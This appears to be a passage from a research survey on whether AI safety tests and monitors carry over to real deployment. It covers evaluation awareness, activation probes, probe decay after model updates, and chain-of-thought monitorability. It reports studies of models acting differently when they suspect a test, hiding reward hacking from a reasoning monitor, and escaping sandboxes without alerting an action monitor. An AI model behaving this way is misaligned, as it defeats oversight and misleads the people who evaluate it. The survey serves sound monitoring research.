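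Agents are harder to simulate because a replayed tool call can't act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model generate the tools' responses. At first, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. That share rose to 49.5% once the simulator had the original session, the codebase, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

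Outside researchers don't have production data, but they can use WildChat's public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data.

Replaying conversations can't replace traditional tests for rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To study such failures, evaluators have to construct the dangerous situation, and those are the tests that models recognise most easily.

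### Does the model act on what it recognises?

The result of a test that a model can recognise still carries over to real use if recognising the test doesn't change the model's behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which changing a model's awareness of being tested shifted its safety behaviour, in different directions for different models. It also cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about testing had little or no effect on the answers.

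How often a model spontaneously mentions being tested is a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. When the UK institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, detection rose from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only mentions would have suggested that the newer model was less aware.

Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models trained to write Python type hints more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled the models' written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The gap in type hints between tests and deployment was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in the other.

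Another approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see what it does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment from Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced remarks about testing and increased misaligned behaviour. This suggests that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test.

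Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, show why this interpretation can be wrong. They identified neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B whose activity changed in sentences where the model said it was being tested, then held those neurons at their average value from the rest of the reasoning. The model almost stopped mentioning testing, but it also refused fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4% even on questions where the model didn't mention testing with or without the intervention.

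To find out why, the researchers repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that lies along a direction associated with refusal. They estimate that losing this part accounted for 48–57% of the drop in refusals. The missing remarks explained only 4–10%, with error ranges that include zero. Unspoken recognition could account for at most the remaining 39–47%.

About half of the effect was therefore unrelated to evaluation awareness. An evaluator who used this intervention to simulate deployment would probably overestimate how often the model complies with harmful requests. The problem may also vary between models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested four steering methods from Claude's model cards on Kimi K2.5. Only one transferred, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness.

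### Reading recognition from activations

A probe can check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, without asking a question that might prime the model. It could also detect suspicions that the model never mentions.

Researchers have tested such probes across datasets. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted probes on six datasets and kept the probe from each with the highest AUROC on a separate benchmark. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, fitted probes for 11 open models on synthetic pairs of prompts and scored them on the same benchmark. The AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.586 to 0.873. When asked directly, the models were right 47.5% to 77.0% of the time. This comparison favours the probes because Manek used the benchmark to choose the best layer. That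 layer ranged from almost the first to almost the last across models, so an operator couldn't have guessed which one to use.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a probe for evaluation awareness reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, on a benchmark not used to fit it. But the probe's score on a given prompt was barely related to whether the model mentioned being in a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the models it was no higher than for a random direction. This could mean that models usually don't mention it when they recognise a test, or that the probe measures something else.

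A probe that classes prompts as tests or real use may be responding to their format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that when real users' messages were rewritten as benchmark questions, a standard probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. It classed none of the conversational prompts from a test dataset as tests. A new probe, trained on test and real-use prompts in both formats, cut the false alarms to 7.2% and detected all the conversational test prompts. However, these examples came from the same datasets as its training data, so it may have learned to recognise the datasets. Neither probe classed any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test.

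All these studies label a prompt by where it came from, not by whether the model recognised it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it takes a prompt to be an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. When told in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, the model added the symbol to less than 1% of its answers on every benchmark.

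The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations before the reply. They used ten probes; the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words; and an Activation Oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. For each method, the table gives the AUROC of the version with the best median.

| Benchmark | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
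|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

No method worked on all four. The BBH scores are also hard to interpret, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

The label is also limited because the trained model mainly reacts to exam-like questions. It added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU but only 5.0% on HarmBench, so the experiment provides little evidence about recognition of safety tests. The methods may also have lost some accuracy because they were built on the original model and applied to the fine-tuned one.

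Montoya and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They trained their probes on contrasts that involved no coding, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71 on coding tasks, even where the reasoning no longer mentioned testing. But both models had been trained to behave differently in tests, which may have made the distinction easier to detect.

A probe can perform better than chance and still be too inaccurate for adjusting a test result. The probe in the table had a median AUROC of 0.661. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, it can classify at most about 61% of each group correctly. In the invented example, where the true misbehaviour rate was 9.6%, adjusting with such a probe gives an estimate of 3.8%, barely above the unadjusted 3.6%. An evaluator who knew the probe's error rates could correct for them, but only if the rates were the same in tests and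 in deployment.

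## When the model itself changes: updates, fine-tuning and new versions

Developers regularly retrain or replace the model behind a product, and may keep the monitors they built for the old one. In the diagram for a frozen model, the selection variable $S$ pointed only at the prompt. A new version adds two arrows:

$$S \rightarrow A_\ell, \qquad S \rightarrow Y_1$$

The arrow into $A_\ell$ means that the same prompt produces different activations after the model changes, so an old probe may read the wrong direction. The same activations can also lead to a different reply because of the arrow into $Y_1$, which conditioning on any set of features can't block. An update confined to the layers up to $\ell$ would not change how activations lead to a reply, but fine-tuning usually changes layers throughout the model. Without observing the new version, an operator therefore can't guarantee that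 a predictor fitted on the old one still holds.

Behavioural signals have the same weakness. A text classifier gives each request the same score as before, even if the new version refuses different requests. The new version may also solve problems without writing down the steps that a monitor relied on. Output probabilities are a narrow exception, because the new model's probability of opening with a refusal still matches how often it does so.

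### Frozen probes on an updated model

Duan tested frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, across up to 12 updates to each model. Fine-tuning did far more damage to the probes than quantization did. How often probes had a large drop, defined as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC, also depended heavily on what they detected.

| Probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Large drops |
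|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests among harmless ones that sound alarming | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The recall figures are rough, because only one or two prompts made up 1% of the negative test set, but they again suggest that AUROC understates the loss for an operator who needs few false alarms. About 14% of the probes had an AUROC below 0.70 after fine-tuning, which Duan counts as unusable, while none did after quantization alone.

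Duan calls the last probe in the table a refusal monitor, but its labels record whether a prompt is really unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. Duan concludes from the probe's stability that retraining a behaviour need not spoil the probe for that behaviour. However, all four labels describe the prompt, so they stay correct whatever the new version does. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can still detect these properties of the prompt from the activations, but not whether the activations still lead to the same behaviour. A probe that predicts refusals depends on both, so it would probably do worse.

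New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information had survived, and the old probes failed mainly because they used the wrong direction. For example, suppose the old model stores harmfulness in the first of two coordinates, so the probe has weights $(1, 0)$. If an update rotates all activations by 90 degrees, a harmful request that used to produce $(3, 0)$ now produces $(0, 3)$, and its score falls from 3 to 0. Rotating the new activations back restores the score.

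Duan's repair does this without labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions.
2. Fit a map $M$ that turns each new activation $h'$ into the old activation for the same prompt.
3. Apply the frozen probe to the result, so that the score is $w \cdot Mh' + b$.

Mapping activations between the two model versions repaired all 111 stale probes in a set of 216 cases. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC, which is a lenient criterion, but most regained much more. The AUROC of the personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The repair failed badly when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, so the map has to match activations from the same prompt in both versions.

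Realignment only corrects how the probe reads the activations, so it can't account for a change in how the model responds to them. These labels couldn't reveal that limit. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to stop refusing chemistry homework. A perfect map turns the new activation for a homework question back into the old one, so a refusal probe predicts what the old model would have done. For common behaviour such as refusals, the operator can easily check for this by running some prompts and counting how many the model refuses.

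Leask and Al Moubayed also rewrote probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten activations, without losing accuracy on the task. Rotating, stretching or shifting the activation space does not affect probes in this form. They found that, in some cases, these transformations partly explained why a probe had transferred poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version, and the structure of the space had changed less than other methods suggested.

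An operator with many probes can also estimate which ones to recheck first. Duan trained a predictor on properties such as the probe's layer, its original accuracy and how well the two classes were separated. The predictor then ranked probes by expected loss. For a kind of update missing from its training data, the rank correlation with the actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unfamiliar model, the predictor was barely better than the table (0.67 against 0.64), but there were only two models, so it had little to learn from.

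### Moving a probe to a different model

A fine-tuned model inherits its coordinates from the base model, but two models with separate training have no reason to share any. When Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length, the probes did no better than guessing. Their paper, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replaces the coordinates with angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. For anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the new description of an input $x$ is

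$$R(x) = \big[s(g(x), g(a_1)), \dots, s(g(x), g(a_k))\big], \qquad s(u, v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $g(x)$ concatenates the activations of all layers, so layers don't have to be matched between models. Models of any size give one angle per anchor. Rotating the activation space doesn't change the angles. For example, the activation $(3, 0)$ is 45 degrees from an anchor at $(2, 2)$, and after a 90-degree rotation the two become $(0, 3)$ and $(-2, 2)$, still 45 degrees apart. Moving a probe to a new model requires running the 300 to 600 anchors through that model, but it doesn't require labels from it.

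The table compares probes trained on the monitored model with probes transferred from another model. The researchers chose the transferred probe that had worked best on the other models for which they had labels. The last column shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, which they did not use in making that choice.

| Probe predicts | AUROC, trained on the same model | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, transferred to GPT-OSS-20B |
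|---|---|---|---|
| Which trivia answer the model will choose | 0.995–1.000 | 0.983–0.999 | 0.986 |
| Which trivia answer is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.944 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.669 |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.524 |

Unlike Duan's labels, the model's own choice is a behaviour, but it is an easy one to predict because the probe reads activations from just before the model writes its answer, including those of the late layers that have almost determined it. Predicting unsafe replies is closer to what an operator needs, but transfer was less reliable for that task. The BeaverTails figure for GPT-OSS is very uncertain because newer models rarely gave unsafe replies to these prompts.

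The failure on maths is clearer. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself had an AUROC of about 0.79, so its activations did contain the information, but the rule from the other models didn't work there. Success on trivia didn't predict this failure. The rule may have failed because GPT-OSS sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, but GPT-OSS differs from the other models in other ways too.

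Transfer also tended to fail on models that were bad at the task. A probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion had an AUROC of 0.948 on multiple-choice questions, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one performed near chance. To save compute, a developer might therefore train a probe on a small model and use it on a large one.

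Within one model, probes on relative representations transferred better than standard probes from competition maths to school word problems. When the model changed too, their AUROC was 0.705, higher than the 0.630 that standard probes reached without a change of model. They also lost less performance than standard probes when the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusal data.

### Training can change what the reasoning reveals

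Training a model against a signal can break the signal, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour without stopping it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

During training, words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Yet features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the grader's access to the reasoning caused the change.

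If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted admissions would have reported an improvement of about 10% even though shortcuts had increased, and one that counted suspicious words would have reported an even larger improvement.

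Pressure on the reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training, and concluded that this probably hadn't made them much harder to monitor. An outside reviewer judged, in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

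Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final training stage that rewards the model when its reasoning reduces uncertainty about its output. The stage uses no labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular detector. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning they had made harder to monitor, for example by training against a monitor. On models with undamaged reasoning, it helped probes and text monitors predict unsafe replies. But a monitor can predict a reply well from reasoning that doesn't reveal why the model gave it, so this reward may not help with hidden motives.

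### Newer models depend less on written reasoning

Written reasoning can also become less useful to a monitor without any pressure on it, if the model relies more on going directly from prompt to reply without using that reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that weaken such a monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains.

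Wang, Low and colleagues found that different stages of development affect the two abilities. Models reasoned better without writing when their base model had lower perplexity, and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. Developers can't easily avoid this effect, because lower perplexity is a basic aim of pretraining.

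Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report a similar trend from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

- Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
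- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

The escape figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result still shows that monitoring a model's actions isn't a dependable substitute for reading its reasoning, because an action monitor can also miss more when the model improves.

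### Which findings carry over to another model?

A finding about one model may hold for another in some respects but not in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five kinds of correspondence between two models:

- Some component in each model does the same job.
- The components appear at a similar point in training.
- They are in similar layers.
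- They interact with other components in the same way.
- They correspond to similar directions or regions in the models' weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of a small model called Pythia. The runs of each size differed only in their random starting point. In all four sizes, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but the layer they appeared in varied much more, especially between sizes. This was an easy test because the heads' function is simple and the models are closely related. Trott also measured only which tokens the heads attended to, not how they affected the output.

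A frozen probe needs the last kind of correspondence because it reads one exact direction. A fine-tuned model may keep enough of that correspondence for the probe to work, but independently trained models generally don't share it. The claim that a linear probe can detect something in a model's activations carries over more easily, as the retrained probes on Duan's updated models and on GPT-OSS show. This gives a developer reason to try training a new probe, but not to assume that the old one works.

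Findings about written reasoning can also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that this control decreased with more post-training. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, can increase it. Both results can be true because post-training also includes other methods, but a developer relying on the earlier trend would have wrongly expected control to decrease. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.
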